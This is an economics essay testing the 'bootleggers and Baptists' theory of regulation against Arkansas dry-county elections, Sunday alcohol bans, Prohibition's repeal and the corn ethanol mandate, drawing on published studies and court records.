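- Legislators are sure to discover the subsidy, and then give the campaigners' money no more weight than the firm's. Even a $40,000 subsidy would then raise the chance only from 29 to 33 per cent, and the extra $10,700 or so of expected gain wouldn't cover its cost.

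The example also shows why rent-seeking is hard to measure. Someone who looked only at the firm's own lobbying would record nothing, because the firm's $40,000 would appear as part of a $50,000 public-interest campaign. Shogren concluded that existing estimates of rent-seeking may well be too low. An estimate could also be too high if it attributed the whole campaign to the firm when the campaigners would have spent their own $10,000 anyway.

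*Bootleggers and Baptists in the Garden of Good and Evil* (Shamoun and Yandle, 2016) cites a 2012 *Time* report on how the Sierra Club took millions of dollars from the natural gas industry and why it stopped. Gas competes with coal, so the industry had a reason to support a group that fought coal pollution. But the Sierra Club had been fighting coal pollution since the 1970s, so the gas money can't explain why it started.

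### The dry counties of Arkansas

In Arkansas, the moral advocates for alcohol bans are mostly actual Baptists, and the firms that benefit are licensed liquor stores. Many of the state's 75 counties ban alcohol sales, so their residents drive to stores in neighbouring counties. The Los Angeles Times' *A spirited fight breaks out over local alcohol bans in Arkansas* describes one such store in Possum Grape, which drew customers from dry areas as far as 60 miles away. Its owner, Mary Jackson, expected her business to suffer if those areas legalised sales.

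In *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, the economist Jeremy Horpedahl studied who opposed alcohol legalisation and who funded the opposition. He used the reports that campaign committees must file with the state, which disclose where their money came from and how they spent it. These reports leave out sermons and unpaid work, so he also searched newspapers and church newsletters.

A county can change its status only by a vote, and campaigners must collect signatures to get one. From 1935, when all counties were wet by default, they needed signatures from 35 per cent of registered voters, and no county held a vote to go dry. In 1942 the state's voters cut the requirement to 15 per cent, and 18 counties went dry within two years. The legislature raised it to 30 per cent in 1985 and to 38 per cent in 1993. The sponsor of the 1993 law said that frequent elections were dividing communities. After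 these increases, campaigners needed far more signatures to hold a vote on reversing a county's decision to go dry than they had needed under the 15 per cent rule.

The 38 per cent rule also changed how opponents had to fight legalisation. Horpedahl points out in *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight* that, in every later election for which he had data, the number of signatures needed was more than half the number of votes cast. If the people who sign a petition also turn out to vote for it, they can win on their own. Of the 21 attempts he counted after 1993 to legalise sales across a county, ten reached the ballot and all ten passed. Advertising before the vote was therefore mostly a waste of money for opponents. They had a better chance if they hired lawyers to get enough signatures thrown out in court.

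In 2006 Marion County became the first to legalise sales under the new rule. A Baptist church organised the opposition a month before the vote. Its committee raised less than $2,000 and spent most of it on signs and newspaper advertisements.

### Sharp County, 2008 and 2012

Two committees opposed legalising alcohol sales in Sharp County in 2008. According to Horpedahl, writing for the Cato Institute, the Committee to Keep Sharp County Dry raised just over $18,000, about $17,000 of it from churches. The Committee to Oppose Alcohol in Sharp County raised just over $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and from distributors across the state line in Missouri. When it registered, the second committee said its purpose was to keep the question off the ballot. Together the two committees spent 94.5 per cent of their budgets on legal fees.

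According to the Arkansas Supreme Court's opinion in *Save Energy Reap Taxes v. Shaw* (2008), the petitioners needed 4,369 signatures and handed in 5,017, of which the county clerk accepted 4,620. Two opponents filed separate complaints through separate lawyers, and a judge combined the cases for trial. He rejected 222 signatures because a canvasser had signed most of her petition sheets before taking them to a notary, 238 because they were on sheets where somebody had signed for somebody else, and one because a husband had signed for his wife. That left 4,159 signatures, 210 too few. The Supreme Court upheld his decision on 16 October, less than three weeks before the election.

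The church committee disliked having its case joined to the other committee's. A member told a newspaper that taking alcohol money had always been "out of the question". Horpedahl sees no reason to doubt this, and the separate committees, lawyers and complaints support it. Sharp County is an example of two groups working separately for the same result.

In 2012 the petitioners tried again. The stores did not form a committee. A church group raised about $11,000 and spent more than three-quarters of it on advertising and nothing on lawyers. It lost, and Sharp County legalized alcohol sales.

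Horpedahl found similar results in other counties. In 2014 and 2016, petitions failed in Craighead, Crawford, Faulkner, Johnson, Randolph and Yell counties, and twice in Independence County. Almost all of these cases had an identifiable store group, and the one in Johnson County raised over $300,000. Eleven counties legalised sales after the Marion County vote, two of them in 2020, and in ten of the 11 the stores formed no group or raised little money. The exception was Saline County in 2014, where a store group raised $157,500. The other side raised more than $700,000, most of it from Walmart, which had by then started backing legalisation.

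Contact between stores and churches also took other forms. In Craighead County, liquor stores in neighbouring counties paid for two committees, Local Citizens for Safety and Prosperity and Craighead Pride. The names made them sound like groups of local residents worried about safety, which comes close to Smith and Yandle's covert form. A television station covering the fight interviewed the director of a religious group, who called the signature gatherers greedy carpetbaggers. The station's reports didn't mention the stores' donations. In the city of Jacksonville, after failing to raise money from churches, a pastor worked openly with nearby liquor stores. He told a newspaper that he and the stores had been honest with each other.

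### Did the stores' money make the difference?

Horpedahl regards these results as strong support for Yandle, but they would look much the same if the stores chose to fight the petitions they expected to defeat. A store owner has more reason to hire a lawyer after hearing that a petition barely exceeds the requirement and that the canvassers were careless than after hearing that it is thousands of signatures over. Stores would then spend money mostly in counties where the petition was already weak.

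The legal challenge almost certainly kept Sharp County dry in 2008. According to the court's figures, the clerk had accepted the petition with 251 signatures to spare, and every petition that reached the ballot in Horpedahl's count passed. It is less clear that the stores' money was essential. The churches had their own lawsuit and, if both committees spent roughly what they raised, must have put about $14,000 or more into legal fees. But the stores' money could have been essential if only their side raised one of the judge's two main objections, because the challenge needed both. Without the rejections for faulty notarisation, or without those for people signing for each other, the petition would have survived by a few signatures. The Supreme Court's opinion doesn't identify which side raised which objection.

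The churches may have lost in 2012 because of their tactics as well as their lack of money. They had $11,000 and spent none of it on lawyers, although a lawsuit had worked in 2008. The petitioners may also have learned from 2008 to collect signatures properly, in which case a challenge would have failed whoever paid for it. Horpedahl calls the stores' absence a puzzle and can only suppose that they no longer thought the fight worth it, which comes close to conceding that they choose which fights to join.

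Stores spent heavily in Saline County and lost, which counts against the idea that they spend only where they are sure to win. Still, they had reason for hope. Opponents persuaded a trial judge that the petition had too few signatures, and the Arkansas Supreme Court did not reverse his decision until 31 October, four days before the election, in *Our Community, Our Dollars v. Bullock* (2014).

Petitions can also fail when the stores do little or nothing to oppose them. In Independence County in 2016, the county clerk refused to count 424 otherwise valid signatures because they were on petition parts that someone from outside the county had also signed, according to *Keep Our Dollars in Independence County v. Mitchell* (Justia, 2017). In Newton County in 2014, neither side formed a committee. A shopkeeper, Denise King, went door to door but fell just short of the 2,200 signatures she needed,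 while a pastor promised to display the names of everyone who signed. He had done the same in neighbouring Boone County in 2010, but the petition there succeeded.

A better test is to compare dry counties that border a wet county with those that have only dry neighbours, where no store is close enough to lose much business if the county goes wet. If store money matters, petitions should fail less often in the counties with only dry neighbours. Store locations don't depend on how well a particular petition is going, which removes some of the problem. The comparison is still imperfect, because people who drive a long way for beer may be keener to sign. A careful study would also compare petitions that had similar numbers of signatures to spare after the clerk's count.

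The Arkansas results tell us less about the Baptists. Churches opposed legalisation both in counties that stayed dry and in counties that went wet, so their presence can't explain the difference. To learn what they contribute, you would need counties where the stores fought without them, and Horpedahl has no clear case. In the two counties where he lacked good evidence of a coalition, local media still suggested some religious opposition. His study gives decent evidence that churches do better when stores pay for lawyers, but it can't show whether the stores need the churches.

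### Could any case count against the theory?

A common objection to Yandle's theory is that it fits any rule once the rule exists. The 2014 book defines Baptists and bootlegging so broadly that almost any law has some supporters of each sort. Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists cause economic losses* quotes the book's definitions, in which Baptists are people who act together for "an avowed higher moral purpose" or to serve the public interest, and bootlegging is political action "in pursuit of narrow economic gains".

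Smith and Yandle themselves described the American bank rescue of 2008 as having a bootlegger but no Baptist. Carden wasn't convinced. When he criticised bailouts in a talk to senior citizens, several objected that they had neither the time nor the savings to sit out a recession. He took this as a hint that the rescue did have Baptists. Carden admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and if a few worried pensioners are enough to count as Baptists, every law will have them.

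Other laws seem to have no bootleggers. Smith and Yandle wrote that moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries are "like a sailboat without a breeze". Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, replies with the example of laws against raising prices after natural disasters. He argues that politicians pass these laws because voters are furious at anyone who profits from a disaster, and that no organised group of advocates or firms needs to ask for them. Local merchants would probably lose by such a law, because even if it kept out competitors who charge more, a possibility Lee considers, it would also hold down the merchants' own prices.

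The price laws are better treated as a counterexample to the claim that every rule needs both groups. A defender of the theory could call the angry voters Baptists and keep looking until they found a merchant who had gained, but the theory would then be useless because it could be made to fit almost any rule. A better approach is to test the weaker claim that having both groups improves a rule's chances.

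The weaker claim can be tested if someone decides in advance what would count as failure. The Arkansas stores that sell the most to residents of a dry county should, if the claim is true, give the most to keep it dry. If distant stores gave as much, they would have a motive other than profit. If moral cover helps firms, a dollar of lobbying should achieve more on safety and environmental rules than on rules with no moral appeal. Firms should also stop supporting a rule once it is changed to protect the public equally well without hurting their competitors.

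The most direct test is to list every proposal of a certain kind, including the failures, and record who backed each one before looking at the result. If proposals backed by both groups succeeded no more often than similar proposals backed by only one, that would be evidence against the theory. Coalitions do sometimes lose. The brewers and the Methodists failed to stop the Salvation Army, partly because its members' non-violence under attack won it attention from the London *Times*. Horpedahl's list of attempts, successful or not, is a much better basis for a test than a collection of striking successes. Votes held after the explanation was proposed would be better still, because nobody could have shaped it to fit them. One example is the vote that Hot Spring County, dry since 1943, scheduled for November 2022, according to the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service's *2022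 Hot Spring County Alcohol Election* (2022).

### From coalition to capture

Calling a rule captured is a more serious charge. Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who makes it must show that the industry deliberately and successfully pushed policy away from the public interest.

Carpenter and Moss compare a motive for capture to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but it isn't enough to convict him. They apply the same caution to a letter that scholars have often quoted as proof of early capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view as it aged. The letter isn't evidence that the commission did so.

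Statistics can mislead in the same way. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, notes that several generations of research have found that agencies and legislatures partly did what the regulated industry wanted. Few of these studies could rule out explanations other than capture, such as ordinary political representation or an overlap between the industry's interest and the public's.

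Sharp County in 2008 shows how demanding the standard is. Intent is unusually easy to prove there, because the stores' committee wrote its purpose on an official form. But reasonable people could disagree about whether policy moved away from the public interest, depending on which of two effects they think matters more. The stores' side helped stop voters from deciding the question, but it also helped enforce a law against people signing petitions for each other, and a canvasser admitted that this had happened.

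They could also disagree about whether dry counties are safer. David Faught, the pastor who promised to display the signers' names in Newton County, told the Los Angeles Times that alcohol sales would bring more drunk driving. Jeff Crockett, a mayor in Boone County, replied that arrests had fallen since his county went wet, from 262 in 2008–2011 to 155 in the years since. But the second period covered less than three years at the time of the 2014 article, so the yearly average had fallen from about 65 to somewhere above 50. The county had also voted to go wet in 2010, during the first period. Neither man's claim settles the question, so even with a written statement of intent, the Sharp County case doesn't prove capture.

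Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently far more common. Their standard also applies when firms weaken a rule or its enforcement, which they call corrosive capture, and they believe most of the recent alarm about capture concerns this kind. Checking only whether firms are behind a restriction, and not whether they are behind its removal, gives a one-sided picture of what firms want.

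### Why a good rule may need bootleggers

A rule that protects everyone tends to attract too little lobbying. Dwight Lee, in an article for the Cato Institute, discusses public goods such as national defence and clean air, which nobody can supply to one person without also supplying them to the neighbours. Markets provide too little of these goods because each person can wait for others to pay. Lee argues that lobbying has the same problem. Someone who writes to a politician or funds a campaign for cleaner air gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so most people leave it to others.

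Bootleggers such as arms makers and towns with military bases press for defence spending much harder than the average citizen does, and firms that profit from pollution rules do the same for clean air. Lee thinks the government would have done less about defence and clean air without them.

The drawback is that the bootleggers shape the result to suit themselves. Lee's examples include weapons that the military didn't want and pollution rules that cost more and achieve less than they should. He also describes how American car makers backed stricter federal fuel-economy standards under President Obama. The new standards spared them a patchwork of state rules and were less strict for light trucks, which were very profitable for American companies. Lee believes that a higher petrol tax could have cut pollution more, at no greater cost. But the tax would also have needed political support, and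 it offered the car makers no such advantages.

Lee doesn't claim to know whether the bootleggers leave the public with too much or too little of a public good. Elsewhere he is much more critical of them, and argues that they mostly reduce people's freedom. Even so, his argument is a reason not to reject a safety rule merely because firms support it. DuPont's interest in selling substitutes for CFCs helped bring about limits needed to protect the ozone layer. Without the bootleggers, a rule like that might not exist.

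## What kept alcohol bans in place and what ended them

If Yandle is right that a coalition makes a rule last, an alcohol ban should be hard to repeal while moral advocates and firms both support it, and easier to repeal once either group stops supporting it. The United States has repealed enough of these bans to test this prediction.

### Sunday bans

American colonies began restricting Sunday trade in the seventeenth century to protect the Christian Sabbath, through what became known as blue laws. In the middle of the twentieth century, many states still closed most shops on Sundays. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1961, reasoning that a state could have non-religious reasons for wanting a common day of rest. Several states still began to repeal theirs afterwards. By the 1990s, the surviving laws mostly restricted takeaway alcohol sales, according to *Does Legalization of Sunday Alcohol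 Sales Increase Crime?* (Lee and Yörük, 2014). Texas shops couldn't sell pots, pans or washing machines on Sundays until 1985, according to the television station WFAA, and the state's 1935 ban on Sunday liquor sales is still in force.

Only six states still ban Sunday sales of spirits in shops: Alabama, Mississippi, North Carolina, South Carolina, Texas and Utah. This list comes from the 2026 version of Spirits United's *Seven-Day Sales*, a page campaigning for repeal. *FIFA World Cup 2026 FAQs*, from the Texas alcohol regulator TABC, also lists liquor stores there as closed on Sundays. The number of states with a ban was 15 in 2006, according to HealthDay's *Sunday Blue Laws Limit Alcohol-Related Crashes, Deaths*, and 12 a few years later, according to Reason's *Free Spirits*. The three counts may define a ban slightly differently, and they leave out cities and counties that forbid Sunday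 sales where their state lets them choose.

### Did the bans save lives?

As the religious argument lost ground, defenders of the bans turned to public health. Their best evidence came from New Mexico, which let shops sell alcohol on Sundays from 1995. *Legalized Sunday Packaged Alcohol Sales and Alcohol-Related Traffic Crashes and Crash Fatalities* (McMillan and Lapham, 2006) compared the state's police reports from the five years before the change with those from the five years after. It found that alcohol-related crashes on Sundays rose by 29 per cent and deaths in them by 42 per cent. HealthDay reported this as 543 more crashes and 42 more deaths over five years.

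The New Mexico study may have been right about that state but a poor guide to others, though. In *Do Blue Laws Save Lives?*, Michael Lovenheim and Daniel Steefel (2011) used nationwide records of fatal road accidents from 1990 to 2009, when 15 states repealed their bans. They compared the change in the fatal accident rate in states that repealed with the change in states that did not. Lee and Yörük summarize the result as "at most a small effect" of the bans. Mark Stehr had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, except that he found that deaths rose in New Mexico. He explained that drinking increased more there after repeal than in other states, that New Mexicans drive more, and that alcohol is involved in a larger share of their road deaths.

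Sunday sales may also cause harms other than fatal accidents. According to Public Health Law Research, a 2010 review of 14 studies concluded that Sunday sales increase both drinking and crashes. Lee and Yörük studied crime in Colorado, Delaware and Massachusetts, which had repealed their bans, and in four states that had not. They found that violent and property crimes between six on Sunday evening and six on Monday morning rose by 13 to 20 per cent after repeal. They found no significant change over the week as a whole, but an increase limited to Sunday night would be hard to detect in the weekly total. Sunday night is one of 14 half-days in a week, so if crimes were spread evenly, even a 20 per cent increase would add only about 1.4 per cent to that total.

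The health argument was therefore disputed but not refuted when the bans were disappearing. States repealed them without waiting for researchers to find Sunday sales harmless. Colorado repealed its ban in 2008, two years after the New Mexico study, and Connecticut did so in 2012, two years after the review. HealthDay reported in 2006 that states were considering repeal because they wanted the tax revenue and the alcohol industry was pressing them.

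### Why liquor stores wanted to stay closed

In Yandle's story, bans on Sunday alcohol sales helped illegal sellers. But in the recent fights over repeal, the businesses defending the bans were often licensed liquor stores, which the bans forced to close on Sundays.

Suppose a store sells $12,000 of alcohol a week and keeps a quarter of that after paying its suppliers. Opening on Sunday would cost it $300 in wages and electricity. Most Sunday customers would otherwise have bought their alcohol on Saturday or Monday. Stehr estimated in 2007 that repealing Sunday sales bans raised total sales of spirits by 3.5 per cent and of beer by 2.4 per cent. If the store's sales rose by 3.5 per cent, it would take in another $420 a week and keep $105 of it, so opening on Sunday would lose it $195 a week.

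If the store stayed closed, a competitor might open and take, say, $1,800 of its weekly sales. That would cost the store $450, so it would lose less by paying $300 to open. Every other store would reason the same way, so all of them would open and end up worse off. A legal ban gives them a day off that none of them could safely take alone. Like the production limit that enriched all twelve firms in the earlier example, the ban has the government stop each firm from gaining at the others' expense.

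Liquor stores have a further reason to want the Sunday ban where they compete with grocery stores for alcohol sales. Grocery stores are usually open on Sundays anyway, so selling beer that day costs them almost nothing extra, and many people do their weekly shopping then.

### Connecticut, Minnesota and Indiana

Connecticut's liquor stores made both arguments against Sunday sales. Their association warned that they would have to pay to open an extra day, that customers would buy beer with their groceries instead, and that stores would cut jobs or close. In 2012 Governor Dannel Malloy proposed allowing Sunday sales and ending the state's minimum prices for alcohol. Legislators approved Sunday sales but kept most of the price rules.

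Connolly, Graziano and colleagues (2023) checked the warnings in *In Cervisia Veritas* by comparing Connecticut's shops with those in 23 other states and the District of Columbia. Beer sales rose at both grocery and liquor stores for about a month, but the increase was gone after seven weeks. Over the next six years the average liquor store was no more likely to close and had no significant change in sales or employment. There was some sign that chains did worse, with sales and employment four years after repeal about 30 per cent below what the comparison predicted, but independent stores showed no such loss.

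Connolly and colleagues conclude that repeal did not harm liquor stores, but they measured sales, not profits. A store that has to staff another day without selling more earns less, and that added cost was half of the owners' complaint. The study is evidence against the owners' claim that grocers would put them out of business, but it leaves their complaint about costs largely untested.

In Minnesota, the liquor stores' trade association also argued that owners would spread six days of sales over seven. The state's House of Representatives voted against Sunday sales in 2015 and 2016. In February 2017, after an election had brought in new members, the House approved Sunday sales by 85 to 45. The Senate followed by 38 to 28, Governor Mark Dayton signed the bill, and stores could open on Sundays from July. The association still opposed the change, but it couldn't persuade the new House as it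 had the previous one.

Indiana's liquor stores did change sides. They had two privileges to defend, because the state banned Sunday carry-out sales and let only liquor stores sell cold beer, while grocery stores and petrol stations could sell it warm. The grocery chains, which had the most influence, stood to gain most from Sunday sales. Petrol stations cared more about cold beer, since drivers like to buy it on the way home. If grocers and petrol stations had fought together for both changes, the liquor stores might have lost both privileges. The liquor stores joined the grocers in supporting Sunday sales and kept their monopoly on cold beer. Governor Eric Holcomb signed the bill allowing Sunday sales in 2018. The liquor stores had spent more than $150,000 on lobbying and given more than $750,000 to lawmakers.

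In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock explained why owners in this position fight so hard. Suppose the cold-beer rule is worth $20,000 a year to a store, and buyers of such businesses expect a 10 per cent return. Someone buying the store will pay about $200,000 extra for it, which goes to the original owner. The new owner earns only an ordinary return on that money and would lose the $200,000 if the rule were repealed, so they have to defend it. Tullock called this the "transitional gains trap".

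### Did bootleggers lobby for Prohibition?

From January 1920 to December 1933, the United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks nationwide. Congress proposed the ban in December 1917 as the Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution, and the states ratified it just over a year later.

There is little evidence that actual bootleggers lobbied for national Prohibition. In *Last Call* (2010), Daniel Okrent describes criminals and Protestant clergy as implicit allies, but adds that nobody is likely to find a cancelled cheque to a politician signed by Al Capone. Criminals don't keep such records, so the lack of a cheque proves little. The closest thing to testimony concerns local bans. In a tribute in the collection edited by Boudreaux and Meiners, the economist Richard McKenzie writes that Yandle drew on his youth in Georgia, where people commonly said that bootleggers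 in the woods supported the Baptist churches' campaigns. This is remembered hearsay and includes no names, dates or payments.

The order of events is a better reason for doubt. Some states were dry before national Prohibition and already had bootleggers, but the large smuggling businesses of the 1920s grew up because of the national ban, so they couldn't have paid for the campaign that produced it. By 1933 they had plenty of money and a strong reason to defend the ban, but any attempt they made to save it failed.

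Brewers and distillers, the lawful firms with the most to lose, opposed the ban ineffectively. Prohibitionists used the war with Germany to portray brewers with German names as traitors. Large national brewers were unwilling to help local ones, which often owned the saloons they supplied. Employers would have gained if, as some prohibitionists argued, sober workers were safer and more efficient. But that gain would have come from sobriety itself and not from a limit on competition, so it was not a rent and does not make employers bootleggers in the theory's sense. Prohibition therefore looks like a rule that moral advocates won with hardly any bootleggers, which counts against the claim that a restriction needs both groups to be adopted.

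### The income tax

The temperance movement had campaigned for prohibition since the mid-nineteenth century, so its demands alone don't explain why Congress acted in 1917. In *The Price of Prohibition*, an essay in the *Arizona Law Review*, Boudreaux and Pritchard argue that Congress couldn't afford prohibition before then.

Liquor taxes had supplied about a third of federal revenue for decades. The modern income tax began in 1913 and at first raised little. It brought in $125 million in 1916, $360 million in 1917 and $2.3 billion in 1918, when it supplied almost two-thirds of the government's revenue. In October 1917, Congress passed the law that produced the 1918 increase, and it predicted fairly accurately how much the law would raise. Two months later it sent the Eighteenth Amendment to the states. On this account, the income tax didn't create the demand for Prohibition, but it removed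 the main obstacle to granting it by replacing the liquor revenue that would be lost.

The Great Depression made the loss of liquor-tax revenue a problem again. Adjusted for changes in prices, income-tax receipts fell by 60 per cent between 1930 and 1933, and total federal receipts in 1932 were 42 per cent below their 1930 level. In February 1933 Congress proposed the Twenty-first Amendment, which repealed the Eighteenth. Liquor taxes then rose from 2 per cent of federal revenue in 1933 to 13 per cent by 1936. Trade unions and rich industrialists, including Pierre and Irénée du Pont, had supported repeal because they hoped liquor taxes would reduce their income taxes. Most taxpayers did get lower rates, but the du Ponts did not.

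Boudreaux and Pritchard cite a leader of the repeal campaign in the House, who admitted in 1934 that without the revenue argument "we would not have had repeal for at least ten years". He was in a position to know, although politicians' explanations of their own victories are not always reliable.

The rest of the evidence is mostly the timing of only two events, adoption and repeal. The war that made the income tax a major source of revenue also brought hostility to German brewers and a campaign to save grain. The Depression reduced federal revenue, but it also brought a new party to power. Three-quarters of the states also had to ratify the ban, and their legislators didn't get to spend the federal income tax. The revenue argument explains repeal better than adoption, because politicians were openly making it in 1933. Boudreaux and Pritchard acknowledge that tax was not the only force and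 that growing public support for repeal helped.

### The beer bill of 1933

On 13 March 1933, nine days after taking office, Roosevelt asked Congress to legalise weak beer without waiting for the Twenty-first Amendment. The beer would be 3.2 per cent alcohol by weight, about the strength of an ordinary American lager. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, so Congress could declare this beer non-intoxicating by an ordinary law. The House passed the bill on 14 March by 316 votes to 97, and the Senate passed its version on 16 March by 43 to 30. The law taxed each barrel at $5, and people expected the tax to raise between $125 million and $375 million a year.

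In *The politics of beer*, Poelmans, Dove and Taylor (2017) examined who voted for it. They measured each state's brewing interests by its breweries per person in 1914 and 1932 and its beer output per person in 1914. They then tested whether these figures predicted the votes after allowing for each legislator's party and general ideology, as well as the state's vote for Roosevelt, its losses in the Depression, its share of Catholics and several other factors.

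Brewing interests predicted support for the bill in every version of the Senate analysis. In the House, the number of breweries predicted support, but the amount of beer did not. Democrats, whose platform had promised legal beer and "a proper and needed revenue" from it, were more likely to vote yes. Legislators from states with a stronger vote for Roosevelt or heavier job losses were no more likely to support the bill. When states later had to change their own laws, those with more brewing tended to move sooner. Beer became legal in 21 of the 48 states on 7 April, the first possible day.

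Poelmans and colleagues conclude that special interests and party mattered and that voters' preferences did not. The conclusion about voters is less secure, because a vote for Roosevelt in the middle of the Depression is a crude measure of support for legal beer. A state with many breweries in 1914 probably also had many beer drinkers, so some of the brewers' apparent influence may have been their customers'. The state elections held later in 1933 to choose delegates to ratify repeal would give a more direct measure of voters' views on alcohol.

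Differences in brewing between states help explain which members of Congress voted for beer in 1933, but not why the vote came that spring. Wisconsin had far more breweries per person than Kansas as early as 1914, yet Congress did nothing for brewers during the 1920s. The empty Treasury and the new Democratic majority are more likely explanations for the timing.

### Three ways to lose a ban

A weaker moral case probably helped end each ban, but it never seems to have been enough on its own. Blue laws had lost most of their religious justification long before liquor stores opened on Sundays. Many Americans ignored Prohibition through the 1920s, yet few called for outright repeal before 1930. Disillusion made legislators less afraid to vote for repeal when someone gave them another reason to.

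As Yandle's theory would predict, Indiana's ban fell because its bootleggers, the liquor stores, changed sides. They gave up the less valuable of their two privileges to save the other. In Minnesota the stores opposed repeal to the end and lost. The brewers of 1933 hadn't switched either, since they had opposed Prohibition all along.

The arrival of a stronger interest fits more of the cases. In 1933 that interest was the government's need for money, which isn't among the shocks on Yandle's list. Revenue was also one of the arguments for Sunday sales, and in Indiana the grocery chains were strong enough to make the liquor stores look for a deal. Minnesota fits less well, because the most obvious change between the 2016 and 2017 votes was in who sat in the legislature.

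These cases are a biased sample because all the bans ended. Texas's ban on Sunday liquor sales, which dates from 1935 and is still in place, is a useful check. The Distilled Spirits Council, the distillers' trade body, has pressed the state to lift it, pointing out that all its neighbours allow Sunday sales. According to WFAA, somebody challenges the ban in every legislative session. It has survived even though the industry is wealthy and few people today would defend the ban on religious grounds alone.

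### Inertia that looks like a coalition

A coalition may be keeping the Texas ban in place, since some churches approve of it and liquor stores save the cost of opening a seventh day. But a law stays in force until a majority repeals it, so the ban could also survive because too few legislators care enough to act.

Boudreaux and Pritchard give the example of laws against adultery. When they wrote in 1994, several states still had them, though nobody enforced them and people broke them freely. Most voters might have favoured repeal if asked, but no organised group stood to gain enough to push for it, so the laws lasted without a coalition defending them.

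A ban's long survival is weaker evidence of a coalition than it seems. Texas legislators normally meet every two years. If a repeal bill had a one-in-ten chance of passing in each session because legislators had other things to do, the ban would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten sessions, or twenty years, with nobody defending it. If an active coalition halved the bill's chances to one in twenty, the ban would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting that long. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing the ban last twenty years, put the probability of a coalition at only about 63 per cent.

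The response to a repeal proposal is much more informative. If inertia is the only obstacle, no one will oppose the bill, and a modest push should be enough to pass it. If firms are defending the rule, they will testify, hire lobbyists and give money, as Indiana's liquor stores did. The repeated bills in Texas show that people have tried to end the ban there, but identifying who is stopping them would require hearing and donation records. The surviving bans in Utah and North Carolina can't depend much on support from private liquor stores, because public bodies run most of the shops that sell spirits in those states.

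A rule that starts without bootleggers can also acquire them later. Boudreaux and Pritchard suggested that legalising drugs might be harder than legalising alcohol had been, because police forces could by then keep money and property seized from dealers. Forty-nine states had laws allowing such seizures in 1990. Police had supported drug laws without that income, but they would lose it if the laws were repealed.

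## Rules on fuel, sweeteners and air fares after their reasons weakened

New evidence about drink had little to do with the end of most alcohol bans. Three US federal policies show more directly what happens to a rule when the evidence behind it changes. The government supported corn ethanol partly as a climate measure, banned the sweetener cyclamate because it might cause cancer, and controlled air fares to prevent ruinous competition. Later research weakened all three reasons. The ethanol mandate and the cyclamate ban are still in force, but the fare controls have ended.

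### A climate argument for an old subsidy

The federal ethanol subsidy began in 1978, when Americans were worried about oil shortages. Twenty years later oil was cheap, and members of Congress from oil states wanted to end the subsidy. It was then worth 54 cents per gallon of ethanol, or 5.4 cents per gallon of petrol containing 10 per cent ethanol.

Yandle's 1999 essay describes how the National Corn Growers Association and the ethanol producers' trade group used Earth Day 1998 to advertise ethanol as a remedy for global warming. Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman and Mary Nichols, a senior EPA official, made similar arguments. Congress extended the ethanol subsidy that June, and Yandle concluded that the appeal to global warming had saved it.

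Yandle shows that the extension followed the campaign, but not that the campaign caused it. Farm-state senators and Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, also supported the subsidy and had other reasons to want it. Nobody Yandle quotes in favour of ethanol came from an environmental group. The growers made the moral argument themselves and officials repeated it, which is close to Smith and Yandle's covert form. The climate argument was therefore added late, to a subsidy that bootleggers already supported.

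Congress then required fuel companies, from 2005, to blend a minimum volume of biofuel into the country's fuel. In December 2007 it greatly increased the required volumes, of which corn ethanol could supply up to 15 billion gallons a year. The 2007 law also required this ethanol to produce at least 20 per cent less greenhouse gas than petrol over its life cycle, but only if it came from plants whose construction began after the law passed, which exempted most of the corn ethanol industry.

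### What researchers found about ethanol's emissions

Corn takes carbon dioxide out of the air as it grows, so burning ethanol puts back carbon that was recently in the air. But when ethanol pushes up the price of corn, farmers plough up grassland to plant more crops, and the soil loses carbon it had stored. How ethanol's emissions compare with petrol's depends heavily on how much land farmers plough and how much carbon each acre loses.

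In February 2008, two months after Congress expanded the mandate, Timothy Searchinger and colleagues estimated in *Science* that corn ethanol would nearly double greenhouse emissions over 30 years, once they counted land cleared around the world. The EPA disagreed, projecting in 2010 that by 2022 corn ethanol's emissions would be 21 per cent below petrol's, just enough to pass the test.

Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, compared actual land use on American farms between 2008 and 2016 with a model of what farmers would have planted without the standard's 2007 expansion. They estimated that the expansion raised corn prices by about 30 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 70 per cent, and added 2.1 million hectares of cropland. All corn growers gained from the higher price, including those who never sold to an ethanol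 plant.

They spread the lost soil carbon over 30 years of ethanol production and added the emissions from extra fertiliser. This came to 38.7 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel, where the EPA had projected a saving of 3.8 grams. Replacing the EPA's figure with theirs raises ethanol's total emissions from 73.2 grams to 115.7. Petrol's are 93.1 grams, so ethanol goes from 21 per cent below petrol to 24 per cent above it.

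Their summary says that ethanol is no better than petrol, but ethanol's emissions were 3 per cent lower in one of their comparisons, which put their land figure into a model from Argonne National Laboratory, a federal research centre.

Critics, including two researchers from Argonne, soon objected to the soil carbon figures (Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues, *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"*, 2022). The US Department of Agriculture reached a similar verdict that December in its *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022). Much of the newly ploughed land had been in a federal programme that pays farmers to keep fields out of production, usually under grass, for 10 to 15 years. The department reasoned that ploughing can release no more carbon than the soil gained during those years. The study's figures imply a loss of 72.7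 tonnes an acre, so the soil would have had to gain 4.85 tonnes an acre each year for 15 years. In the department's own model, the gain is about 0.4 tonnes.

*Reply to Taheripour et al* (2022) had already answered some of this. It pointed out that owners had enrolled more than a third of such land for at least two contracts, so it had stored carbon for longer than 15 years. It also said that nobody had properly checked Argonne's soil figures against field measurements. But USDA found that even if the land had been under grass for 30 years, the implied gain would be 2.42 tonnes a year, about six times USDA's own figure.

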